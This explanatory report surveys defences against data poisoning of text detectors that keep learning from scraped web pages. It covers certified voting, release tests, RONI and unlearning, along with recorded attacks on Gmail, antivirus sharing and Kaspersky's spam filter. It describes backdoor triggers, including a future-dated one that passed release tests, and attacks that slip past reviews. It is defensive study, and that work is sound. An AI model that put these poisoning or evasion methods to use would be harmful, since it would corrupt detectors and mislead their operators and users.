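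The certificate holds regardless of what the five pages contain or how much the attacker knows. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool the models without poisoned training data. It guarantees only that so few pages couldn't have changed the verdict, which may still be wrong.

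This lowers accuracy, because each model trains on only a small part of the data. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results for two image datasets. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or removed with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Training data | Models | Accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
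| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |

Nine photographs are only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training data. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) says that voting assumes the poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset. To certify a verdict against 100 planted pages, the hypothetical detector would need at least 201 models that all agreed, each trained on about 50 of the night's pages.

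Results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, for example through false user reports. Every model can then learn from the text of all the examples but only its own group's labels. This doesn't help against an attacker who writes the pages. With 1,000 models, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

An operator could also group pages by domain instead of by content. All pages from one domain would go to the same model every night, and the certificate would count poisoned domains rather than pages. With 101 models, a vote of 76 to 25 would withstand 25 poisoned domains, however many pages each one supplied. With a 90-day window, each model would learn from about 8,900 pages. This follows from the same argument as the original certificate, but Levine and Feizi tested only images, which have no domains.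 The protection would also depend on how much a domain costs an attacker.

Later methods try to get larger certificates from the same data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models, so that their training data overlap. *Run-Off Election* (2023) builds on both ways of dividing the data and adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes, which makes no difference for a detector with only two classes.

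### Votes over time

Wang and Feizi divide the data by date instead, which suits a detector that retrains regularly. They train one new model per period on that period's data and let the latest k models vote. With monthly periods, an attack that began three months ago can have changed only the last three models, even if the attacker supplied every page in those months. The guarantee therefore covers attacks up to a certain length, however many pages they poison.

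They tested this by classifying 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. With 24 monthly models, a sizeable share of the predictions were safe from any attack that had begun within the last 8 to 11 months. For attacks that could have happened at any time, the guarantee covered those lasting up to 6 to 9 months. Accuracy stayed close to the 54.1% of a single model trained on the latest month, which was low partly because there were so many categories.

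The method needs little extra computing. The operator still trains one model per period but keeps the old ones. If all the models share one large network that reads the text and differ only in a small final layer, as they did in this test, a vote takes little more computing than running one model.

The guarantee holds only if page dates are accurate, so an operator would have to use the date on which the crawler first fetched a page, not the one in the page's code. The guarantee also fails if an attack lasts long enough. When all 24 models agree, an attacker has to change the output of at least 12 of them to change the result, and a content farm that publishes planted pages every day will reach that number after a year.

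Genuine changes in the data also need a majority vote to take effect. If a new language model appears and only the monthly models trained since its release recognise its text, they won't have a majority until the thirteenth month. With the headlines, the value of old data varied by subject. For world news, a model trained on the latest month was right 59.0% of the time, compared with 25.6% for one trained on the latest twelve months. For travel, the longer period was better, at 62.3% against 52.3%. An operator could use shorter periods, such as 25 models trained nightly, so that the detector adapts in 13 days, but a patient attacker could then outvote the unpoisoned models in the same time.

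## Testing updates against held-out reference data

Poison that gets past the filters and update limits can still show up in a new version's verdicts. To look for it, an operator tests each new version before release on a reference set of trusted, labelled examples that never enter training.

### The release test

Suppose the operator of the invented detector has 10,000 harmless reference pages and 2,000 machine-written ones. Before each update, the pipeline removes from the crawl any page that matches a reference page, including near-copies on other sites. Otherwise the detector could do well on the reference pages just because it had trained on them.

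After the update, the version in service and the new candidate both score all 12,000 pages. The operator compares their false positives and false negatives, then lists every page whose verdict changed. Somebody reads the listed pages and looks for something they share, such as a subject, a site or a name. If nothing looks wrong, the operator releases the candidate. If errors have risen, or the changed pages share an unexplained feature, the operator keeps the current version in service while investigating. If the operator discovers a problem only after release, they can roll back to an earlier version.

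The test has to cover both harmful and harmless pages, especially if the operator resets the threshold for each version. If every version flags exactly 1% of the harmless reference pages, false positives can't rise, and the damage appears as false negatives. Nelson and colleagues tested a similar approach on SpamBayes by recalculating the filter's thresholds with half of the training mail. Under the dictionary attack, the filter no longer marked legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mail.

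### Testing each page before accepting it

A release test judges a whole night's pages together. In the SpamBayes study, Nelson and colleagues also proposed a check on single messages, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It measures what each message does to accuracy before the filter may learn from it. They drew five small samples from the existing mail, each with 20 messages for training and 50 for testing. For every new message x, they trained a filter on each sample with and without x and averaged the change in errors:

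I(x) = (1/5) Σ [E(Tᵢ + x) − E(Tᵢ)]

Tᵢ is the training part of sample i, and E counts the errors on the 50 test messages. A high I(x) means that training on message x increases errors, so the filter doesn't train on it. The effect of adding one message is visible with samples of 20, whereas it would hardly change a filter trained on thousands.

RONI caught every message in the dictionary attack and rejected none of the 120 ordinary messages. On average, each dictionary message reduced the filter's correct verdicts on legitimate mail by at least 6.8, while ordinary spam reduced them by at most 4.4, so a limit between those numbers separated the two kinds of message. In a larger follow-up by the same researchers, RONI again caught every dictionary message but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. At that rate, the hypothetical detector would reject roughly 300 legitimate pages a night.

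RONI failed against the focused attack, which targets one future message that the test messages probably don't resemble. In the follow-up, it rejected only 7% of attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words. When the attacker knew all the words, it rejected 25%, but the filter still misjudged 79% of the targets.

Attackers can also spread the harm over many examples. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) describes an attack in which each poisoned example copies only a few of the target's features. Each example has almost no effect alone, but together they change how the classifier labels the target. RONI undid none of these attacks on the two systems where it could run, a detector of malicious Android apps and a predictor of which software flaws criminals would exploit. A variant that measured each example's effect on the target itself undid 15% and 40%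 of the attacks, respectively. To use that variant, an operator would have to know in advance which text the attacker wanted to affect.

Later tests on other kinds of model were also discouraging. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested RONI on models that predict numbers and found that it sometimes did worse than no defence. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) found RONI insufficient for models trained on many contributors' data when those data differed from the test data. A detector that learns from the web has the same difficulty, because an honest page in an unfamiliar style may lower accuracy on familiar pages.

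RONI takes too much computation for most detectors at web scale. With five samples, it needs five extra training runs per page, or 50,000 a night for the invented detector. In the SpamBayes follow-up, it made training take about a hundred times as long, although that filter only counts words. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* could not apply RONI to a neural image classifier because that would have meant training more than 50,000 networks for each rejection limit.

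An operator could instead test all the pages from one domain together, which would need far fewer runs and might catch pages that are harmful only in combination. A poisoner who controls many domains could still keep each domain's effect small.

### What an average hides

The focused attack got past RONI because the test messages were mostly about other things. A nightly release test has the same blind spot if the operator looks only at the overall error rate. Suppose the current version flags 1% of the 10,000 harmless reference pages. If the operator had drawn a different random sample of the same size, the rate would have come out slightly differently. The standard error, the typical size of that difference, is

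√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.01 × 0.99/10,000) ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1 percentage points. Now suppose that ten of the pages are about one small newspaper's town, and a poisoned update makes the detector flag all ten. The false positive rate rises from 1% to 1.1%, a change of just one standard error. An operator who investigated every change that small would be investigating constantly.

The standard error overstates the uncertainty here because both versions classify the same pages. But retraining also changes how the detector classifies some pages even without poisoning. For example, 15 other pages might become false positives in the same update while 15 old false positives disappear.

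| Harmless reference pages | Number | Flagged before | Newly flagged | No longer flagged | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the town | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All others | 9,990 | 100 | 15 | 15 | 100 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 25 | 15 | 110 |

The first row is unusual, even though the total is not. If each page had the same 0.15% chance of becoming a false positive, all ten pages on a subject would essentially never do so by accident. Even two out of ten would happen only about once in 10,000 tries. Suppose an operator divides the set into 1,000 subjects of ten pages and checks them every night. An alert set to trigger at two new false positives in one subject would cause a false alarm about every ten nights, while a threshold of three would cause one about every seven years. False alarms would be more frequent with real pages, because pages on one subject share words and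 an unpoisoned update can change several of their verdicts together.

Comparing each updated classifier only with the previous night's version can miss slow poisoning. An attack that raises the false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points every night never produces a large change from one night to the next, but it doubles a 1% rate in ten nights. The operator can catch this by also comparing each update with a fixed version from a few months earlier.

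### Changed verdicts and separate subjects

Researchers call a change from a right verdict to a wrong one a negative flip, a term from *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020). The negative flip rate is the number of such changes divided by the number of test items. The positive flip rate counts changes from wrong to right in the same way, so

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

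Accuracy stays the same whether an update flips 1% of items from right to wrong (negative flips) and 1% from wrong to right (positive flips), or 10% each way. Some researchers divide the number of negative flips by only the items that the old version got right, as *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) does, instead of by all items. If the old version caught half of a new language model's articles, this doubles the negative flip rate for those articles, so an operator needs to know which rate a tool reports.

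Negative flips are common without any attack. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured them in detectors that learned from successive batches of apps. After an update, the detectors missed up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught, sometimes even though their average performance had improved. The operator of a text detector should therefore expect many changed verdicts after an ordinary nightly update, and needs to know the usual number to recognize an unusual one.

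Ghiani and colleagues roughly halved negative flips by adding a training penalty for changing the output on items the old version had judged correctly. With fewer flips to review, a poisoned subject would be easier to see. But the method uses the training labels to decide which old verdicts were correct. If the old version rightly flags a planted machine-written page and the pipeline labels it human-written, the method counts the old verdict as an error and gives it no extra protection.

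It makes sense to test subjects separately because an attack can target one kind of input. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020), Jagielski, Severi and colleagues studied an attacker who, much like someone who publishes web pages, can add training examples but can't alter other people's, doesn't know the exact training data, and can't change the inputs the finished model will judge. With 126 poisoned images, they made a classifier misjudge 74% of one group of similar photographs, while its accuracy on everything else stayed about the same. On pictures of faces, 29 poisoned images raised the error rate in one group by 50%. They also ran the attack on film reviews, and found that several existing defences had limited success against it.

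Jagielski and colleagues found some of their target groups by clustering items that a neural network represented in similar ways. An operator can cluster the reference set in the same way, which would produce groups that nobody had thought to list as subjects.

Small groups of trusted pages give weak evidence. If the detector flags none of ten pages about a subject, its true false positive rate on that subject could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To lower that limit to 1%, the operator would need about 300 pages with none flagged. Doing this for 1,000 subjects would take about 300,000 trusted pages.

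Testing a name or phrase takes less work than testing a subject. The operator can insert the newspaper's name into 1,000 harmless reference pages and count how many verdicts change. With a word-based detector, the operator can also list the words whose weights have changed most since the last release and test those first.

### Weaknesses of the reference set

A reference set refreshed from the crawl can make a poisoned detector score better than an unpoisoned one. Suppose the operator replaces the 10,000 harmless reference pages with newly scraped ones, and 100 of these are planted machine-written articles labelled "human". An unpoisoned detector flags the planted articles, and the test counts them as false positives, so its measured false-positive rate is about 2%. A version that has learned to pass them scores about 1%. Google's release tests for its phishing classifier had a similar weakness,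 because the same pipeline labelled the training and test pages.

Careful human review helps, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that some poisoned examples have plausible labels and escape notice. It also points out that a defender with plenty of trusted data could avoid the problem by training only on that data. For a detector, this works only as long as somebody keeps supplying new trusted text.

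An attacker who knows which pages are in the reference set can test poison on a substitute detector and keep only what doesn't change the verdicts on those pages. The accumulative attack on images did much the same by stopping its preparation whenever accuracy fell too far. Keeping the set secret makes this harder, but poison aimed at a single obscure subject probably won't affect the reference pages anyway. The set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because after hundreds of releases the pipeline's settings may suit these pages better than the rest of the web. A second set, used only a few times a year, would show whether that has happened.

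Backdoors are the hardest case because a poisoned version can pass every test in this section if no reference page contains the trigger phrase. The operator would have to look for the trigger in the training data instead. Poisoned examples often form a small, tight cluster in a network's internal representation, and the operator can test phrases that are unusually common in such a cluster by inserting them into reference pages. A cluster doesn't prove poisoning, since a supplement seller's articles might form one, but so would a press release that 50 sites had reprinted.

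### An old set and a recent one

A reference set that never changes lets the operator compare this year's versions of the classifier with last year's. It also shows whether the classifier has forgotten how to recognise older material. *MADAR* (2025) describes how an attacker can exploit a malware detector that learns only from new samples, by bringing back old malware that the detector no longer recognises. A content farm could similarly generate pages with an old language model whose output the classifier no longer recognises. The archived pages from before 2022 are well suited to a fixed reference set.

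But an old reference set can't be used to measure false positives on current slang, new subjects or writing by people who have picked up a chatbot's habits. For that, the operator needs recent text from known authors, so that the labels don't depend on the crawl. This probably means paying writers. At an assumed $20 per article, 500 articles would cost $10,000. The standard error at a 1% false positive rate would be about 0.4 percentage points, so the operator could reliably detect only large changes.

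Comparing results on the old and recent sets also helps explain why a candidate's performance changed. If it does worse on old pages and better on recent ones, it may be adapting to real changes in writing while losing some of what it learned earlier. If it does worse on the verified recent pages but appears to improve on held-out pages from the crawl, the crawl's labels are suspect. This comparison can separate poisoning from drift only if the recent set covers the writing that the attack affects, so part of the budget should go to subjects that someone has a motive to target.

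The recent set needs replacing as it ages. Each time, the operator can run the same detector version on the old and new articles before retiring any old ones, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the detector.

### Rolling back and retraining

Rolling back to an earlier version is the quickest way to recover. A detector the size of RoBERTa-base takes up about half a gigabyte, so a year of nightly versions would fit on an ordinary disk. But the operator has to find a version from before the poisoning began, which may be weeks before anyone noticed it. The older version will also miss text from language models released since then.

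Rollback doesn't remove the planted pages from storage. If the detector retrains on a 90-day window, the next run will learn from them again. The operator has to find and delete the pages before retraining, along with any examples that a chatbot generated from them. If the detector labels its own training data, the labels that the poisoned versions assigned are suspect too.

With online learning, the operator can load the last trusted version and retrain it on every later batch without the bad pages. Replaying 30 nights of the hypothetical detector's crawl in batches of eight would take about 37,500 steps, compared with about 112,500 steps per pass to retrain from scratch on the 90-day window.

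Even complete retraining can exclude only the bad pages that have been identified. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that a retrained model can't serve as the standard for a full recovery when unidentified poison remains in the data. In image tests where 1% of the training data was corrupt, removing 80% of the corrupt examples and retraining was not enough to undo the harm.

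### Removing the influence of known pages

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples without retraining from scratch. Researchers developed many unlearning methods to honour requests to delete personal data, and hoped these would also remove poison. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight methods in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) under generous conditions, giving each method every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. No method matched retraining across the attacks tested.

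The methods did worse against some attacks than others. After 1,250 poisoned images lowered an image classifier's accuracy to 69.6%, continuing to train it on the clean images raised accuracy to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% that retraining achieved. But continued training usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a language model to judge film reviews and poisoned 1.5% of the data so that the model would misjudge any review containing a trigger word. None of the methods they tried on this model removed the effect.

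Two reasons have been proposed for why clean training is slow to undo poisoning, and both were tested on simple linear models. The first is that poisoned examples move the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing the move takes more steps. The second is that the move is nearly at right angles to the direction in which clean examples push the weights, so further clean training hardly reverses it. The extreme case in a word-based detector is the weight of a word that appears on no clean page, because clean examples don't change that weight at all.

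A more direct method is gradient ascent, which reverses the training step on the poisoned examples. Suppose planted pages labelled "human" have taught the logistic-regression detector to pass any page containing a certain trigger phrase. Ordinary training on a planted page lowers the weight of each word on it by ηp, where p is the probability that the page is machine-written. Gradient ascent raises each weight by ηp instead. As the weights rise, p rises and the steps get larger, so the phrase's weight can rise past zero. If the operator continues for too long, the detector will flag harmless pages that contain the phrase.

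Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026) call this problem trigger shifting in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*. Their method inserts the suspected trigger into copies of clean texts and trains the model to treat each text and its copy alike. They tested it on classifiers of sentiment, hate speech and news topics, using five language models and three kinds of trigger. The method beat the best earlier one in 30 of 45 combinations, but some failures were large. In one test, a treated news classifier correctly labelled only 46.8% of texts containing the trigger, compared with 78.5% for a classifier retrained on clean data.

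The method works only if the operator can identify the trigger. Chapagain and colleagues used clustering to find likely poisoned examples, but they didn't measure how many it missed. They also poisoned 10% of the examples outside the attacker's chosen class, a far larger share than the 100 planted pages make up in the invented detector's crawl. A smaller cluster would probably be harder to find. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) examines whether training a language model to ignore known triggers also weakens unknown ones, which could help when the operator can't identify the trigger.

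The evidence against unlearning is mixed. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) found that gradient ascent could remove backdoors from a model that matches images with captions if the researchers had the true trigger. The method was unstable, however, and when they had to estimate the trigger, removing the backdoor often substantially reduced ordinary accuracy. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated backdoors without the original training data, using a small set of similar corrupted examples. That could help an operator who had already deleted old crawls. *MUBox* (2025) found that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even though its tests assumed that the operator had already identified the poison.

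For most detectors, retraining is a better choice than unlearning. Unlearning saves the most computing on models that cost millions of dollars to train, whereas Google retrained its phishing classifier every day. An operator might use unlearning as a stopgap during retraining. Either way, the repaired version should go through the release test again, with new reference pages about whatever the attacker targeted.

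## Recorded attacks, operators' practice and official guidance

The documented attempts to poison detectors in everyday use targeted email and malware detectors. Attackers supplied their data through user reports and shared files, not web pages. Much of what is known about these attempts comes from the companies that ran the detectors.

### Gmail's "not spam" reports

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter, which Bursztein knew about from his work on Google's defences against abuse. Some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported large amounts of spam as "not spam". Between late November 2017 and early 2018, they made at least four large-scale attempts to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate email this way. Bursztein doesn't say how many reports they sent or whether more spam got through.

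NIST describes the attacks differently, saying that attackers sent millions of emails to poison the filter at about the time Microsoft released its Tay chatbot in 2016. The two accounts could be partly compatible, since spammers must get spam into accounts they control before they can report it as harmless, but the dates don't match. Bursztein is the better source because he wrote about Google's own observations, while NIST relies on another publication.

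Unlike the messages in Graham-Cumming's test, a false "not spam" report puts the harmless label directly on the spam.

Bursztein recommends three safeguards. The first is to keep a small group of users or network addresses from supplying much of the training data, by capping each user's contribution or giving each further report from the same user less weight. If an account's first report counts fully, its second counts half, its third a third, and so on, then a thousand reports from one account have a combined weight of about 7.5. One report from each of a thousand accounts would have a combined weight of 1,000. Bursztein notes that such limits across the industry have helped create a busy black market in accounts and network addresses. The protection therefore depends on the price of an account, much as a cap per domain depends on the price of a domain.

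The other two safeguards are tests run before launch. The operator compares the new classifier with the previous one, for example by running both on the same traffic, and checks that the new one correctly classifies a curated "golden" set of attacks and normal content. Gmail also combines a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and some methods that Google keeps secret. Bursztein recommends such combinations against evasion, but they should also help against poisoning, because poisoning one component may not change the final classification.

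People also use false reports against legitimate content. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to push down CNN's app in the app stores. Bursztein advises operators not to penalise anyone on the strength of user feedback alone. He also warns against assuming that content owners are responsible for abuse that benefits them, since attackers sometimes promote innocent people's content to get those people punished. An operator who vets sources could make the same mistake. If the operator of the invented detector dropped every site that carried planted text, someone could remove a newspaper from the training data by posting such text in its comments.

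### Doctored files in antivirus software

Antivirus companies share suspicious files and verdicts, partly through Google's VirusTotal service. In August 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of the Russian company Kaspersky Lab, speaking anonymously, had accused it of exploiting this sharing to sabotage rivals, including Microsoft, AVG and Avast. They said that Kaspersky's engineers inserted bad code into copies of important files found on many PCs and sent the copies anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' software would flag the doctored copy and, if the original looked similar enough, flag the original too. The former employees said this went on intermittently for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013.

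Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". The company said it had itself suffered false positives in 2012, after an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. Leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to share information about the attack, and Kaspersky said it was still unclear who was behind it.

The evidence that somebody doctored files is much stronger than the evidence about who did it. Microsoft's antimalware research director, Dennis Batchelder, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that their antivirus program had quarantined printer code. He took about six hours to work out that someone had added bad code to a copy of the legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands of good files that somebody had altered to look bad. AVG's former technology chief described waves of bad samples,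 usually four a year for about four years, which stopped after the company added special filters and improved its detection engine. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident, and the former employees declined to describe any specific attack in detail.

In 2010, Kaspersky openly showed how easily a false verdict could spread. According to Reuters, the company told VirusTotal that it considered ten harmless files malicious, and within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. Kaspersky's own statement mentions 20 files. Boris Sharov, the head of its Russian competitor Dr.Web, described a similar experiment to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later about half of all products did. Sharov was not convinced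 that Kaspersky had attacked anyone, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims.

A text detector that takes its labels from another detector could spread errors in the same way. A further problem is that the label "malicious" was arguably correct for the doctored files. NIST calls an attack clean-label poisoning when the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. It gives malware classification as a realistic setting, because anyone can submit a file and somebody else's antivirus signatures then supply the label.

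On the web, a content farm could copy a newspaper's articles and add a few machine-written paragraphs to each. A pipeline might reasonably label these copies machine-written, and the detector could then learn to treat the newspaper's usual phrases as signs of machine writing. More careful labelling wouldn't prevent this. The comparison with antivirus software is loose because Reuters doesn't say how much the affected products relied on trained models rather than fixed signatures and rules.

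NIST also lists a case from MITRE ATLAS, a public database of attacks on AI systems. Someone submitted similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform to make VirusTotal's classification system misclassify the family. NIST points out that such attacks rely on the operator continuing to update the model after its release.

### Kaspersky's attack on its own spam filter

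Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* gives a more detailed account of a working detector, which Kaspersky's own researchers attacked. The detector, DeepQuarantine, is a neural network that holds back suspicious emails until the company's spam filters have had time to update. It uses technical headers, such as the order of the fields, the name of the mail program and the message's identification code, and doesn't read the message itself.

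The training data come from customers who have agreed to share them. Kaspersky's anti-spam engine scans each customer's mail and sends the headers to the company along with its verdict, which becomes the training label. An outsider can therefore choose both the example and, in effect, the label. In the researchers' scenario, the attacker wants a rival company's mail to be quarantined. The attacker sends Kaspersky's customers messages that copy the style of that company's headers and have known phishing links in the body, so the engine is almost certain to classify them as spam.

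The researchers simulated this by adding fake headers to their data, without sending any mail. In the first experiment, the model tended strongly to quarantine the victim's real emails once more than 5% of the training emails were poisoned. With 100 million training emails, an attacker would have to send more than five million messages, which the researchers thought their monitoring would probably detect.

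In the second experiment, the attack needed only 100,000 of 100 million messages (0.1%). Some mail programs write the time into a message's ID, so the researchers gave the fake headers a timestamp matching the new model's release date. The model learned to quarantine mail from the victim if it carried that date. In a third experiment, they set the timestamp a year ahead, and the release tests showed no sign of the attack.

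Such a trigger is unusual because the victim supplies it. A newspaper's articles may well carry the date too. If the hypothetical detector kept datelines during extraction, an attacker could try to get one newspaper flagged on a chosen day, such as the day before an election. Deleting dates before training would remove this trigger with little downside.

Precision and recall hardly changed in any of the experiments, partly because the researchers put the same share of poison into the test data as into the training data, as would happen if both came from the same stream of mail. A model that had learned to call the fake headers spam was therefore scored as correct on those test items. The victim's real emails were also too small a part of the traffic to change either measure much.

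The researchers then looked for a better way to compare the old and new models. Standard statistical tests found significant differences even between two clean models when the sample was large, and with a small sample they often missed the attack because few or none of the victim's emails were in it. The researchers settled on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of scores must move to become another. For n emails, the operator sorts the old model's scores a and the new model's scores b from lowest to highest and calculates

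W = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Suppose the sample has 10,000 legitimate emails, 100 of them from the victim, and the new model raises the scores of those 100 from 0.1 to 0.9 but leaves the rest unchanged. The distance is 100 × 0.8/10,000 = 0.008. If clean retraining usually produces a distance of about 0.002, the operator will notice. If only ten of the emails are from the victim, the distance is 0.0008, too small to stand out from the changes clean retraining produces. Kaspersky's researchers estimated the normal range from models trained on clean data from different periods. Their test flagged most of the poisoned models but missed those with the delayed trigger. For those, they recommend auditing the training data.

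### Why poisoning through web pages may go unrecorded

Neither NIST's list of real poisoning attacks nor the cases above include a case of someone using scraped pages to shift a detector's behavior. Poison Fountain feeds bad text to crawlers, but it targets language models. A successful attack on a text detector could have happened without becoming public.

Microsoft's team investigated because customers had trouble with their printers. A content farm whose articles start to pass as human has no reason to complain, and readers are unlikely to know that a detector missed anything. False positives do produce complaints, but they have many innocent causes. Security executives told Reuters that this was one reason the damage to antivirus software was hard to assess, and that companies caught many incidents after only a few customers had suffered. A planted web page with the wrong label also looks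 just like an honest labelling error.

Operators who find an attack may prefer not to disclose it. Batchelder told his staff not to identify the culprit, because he wanted to fix the weakness instead. The antivirus companies discussed their incidents in private. Kaspersky's researchers advise "extreme care" in disclosing how a model is trained, since attackers could use the details.

Such attacks may also be rare because an attacker can evade a detector just by finding the right rewriting prompt, as Ren and colleagues' agent did. In Pangram's published recipe, the human-written training text ends in 2021, so new pages can't enter it. The lack of known attacks on detectors built this way is weak evidence of how a detector trained on fresh pages would fare.

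### What operators disclose

To judge a detector's exposure to poisoning, an outsider needs to know whether scraped pages enter its training data, where their labels come from and what tests a new version must pass before release. Google published all of this for its phishing classifier in 2010, and Kaspersky's researchers published much of it for DeepQuarantine.

Companies that sell detectors of machine-written text have disclosed some details of how they train them. Pangram gives a cut-off date for its human training text, Turnitin gives none, and GPTZero explains how it uses disputed verdicts. Pangram's stated reason for its 2026 update suggests that it retrains in response to new language models, not only on a schedule. An outsider could not calculate from these statements how many planted pages could reach a training run.

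Full disclosure would help attackers, since one who knows that the cap is 20 pages per domain can stop at 20. But an operator can reveal where labels come from, how often new versions appear and how each version performs on a secret reference set, without revealing the set or the exact limits. Customers would then learn most of what they need, and an attacker would learn little that a few weeks of observation wouldn't reveal.

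### Guidance from NIST and the security agencies

NIST offers its 2025 taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidance. The taxonomy sorts poisoning by effect and reviews the defences against each kind, but doesn't prescribe a retraining schedule or a maximum error rate. According to NIST, operators can usually detect attacks on overall performance by monitoring standard measures such as precision and recall, but attacks on a few chosen inputs are "notoriously challenging" to defend against. For these targeted attacks, NIST suggests access controls, cleaning the data, and keeping verifiable records of where data came from. Access controls do little to protect a classifier that learns from public pages, but records of origin would help the operator find and delete everything that one domain had supplied.

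NIST also describes poison forensics, which traces an error discovered after release back to the training examples responsible. An operator could use this to find which examples to remove before retraining. NIST cautions, though, that most defences against backdoors were designed for image classifiers. It also cites research showing that a backdoor can't be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack.

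*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives more practical advice, mainly for organisations that use AI in government, defence and critical infrastructure. The agencies consider testing and validation necessary whenever new data or user feedback enters a model, and recommend cleaning the data before any process that adjusts the model's parameters. The operator of the invented detector would therefore have to run a full check every night. With online learning, the operator would have to hold back the night's pages until the check was finished, instead of training on each page as it arrived.

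The agencies are wary of data crawled from the web because it has no trusted curator to spot malicious edits and no original version to compare a page with. They advise organisations that lack the resources to check such data not to use it until some "trust infrastructure" exists. Few operators of small detectors could check 10,000 pages a night by hand, so a strict reading would rule out most continual learning from scraped pages. An operator could follow the advice more easily by generating harmful examples in-house and taking human examples from a short list of verified writers, but the resulting detector would be narrower.

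The agencies suggest that gradual changes in performance are more likely to be drift and abrupt ones more likely to be an attack. Both suggestions suit text detectors poorly, because a new language model can cause an abrupt drop and an attacker can poison the data gradually. An operator who relied on this guidance could spend time investigating the release of a new model and miss the poisoning.

If there are few poisoned examples, the agencies also suggest adding more clean training data to outnumber them. This can help against an attempt to shift the detector's judgement of all articles, but Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest it would do little against an attack that uses a trigger phrase.

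### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on data poisoning, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. Paragraph 5, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the technical solutions must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning. The Act doesn't specify the measures, so an operator could choose among source vetting, update limits and release tests according to the risk.

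Paragraph 4 requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the systems' later inputs. A detector that trains on its own outputs has this kind of feedback loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 paper, notes that such loops can also change the data a model receives. This could happen with a text detector if writers changed their style to avoid being flagged and the operator then scraped the new text.

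Most of the detectors discussed here probably fall outside Article 15. The European Commission names spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, for which the Act introduces no rules. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that may determine someone's access to education or the course of their working life, such as exam-scoring software. A detector of machine-written essays could come close to that description if a university used its results to fail students. It would be much less likely to qualify as high-risk if a website used it to sort articles.

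Article 15 doesn't apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the original deadline for high-risk uses in areas such as education and employment was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act to move that date to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act will generally cover systems already in use by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Nightly retraining changes a detector's weights but arguably not its design, so a private operator could argue that an older high-risk detector may keep learning from new pages for years without having to meet Article 15.
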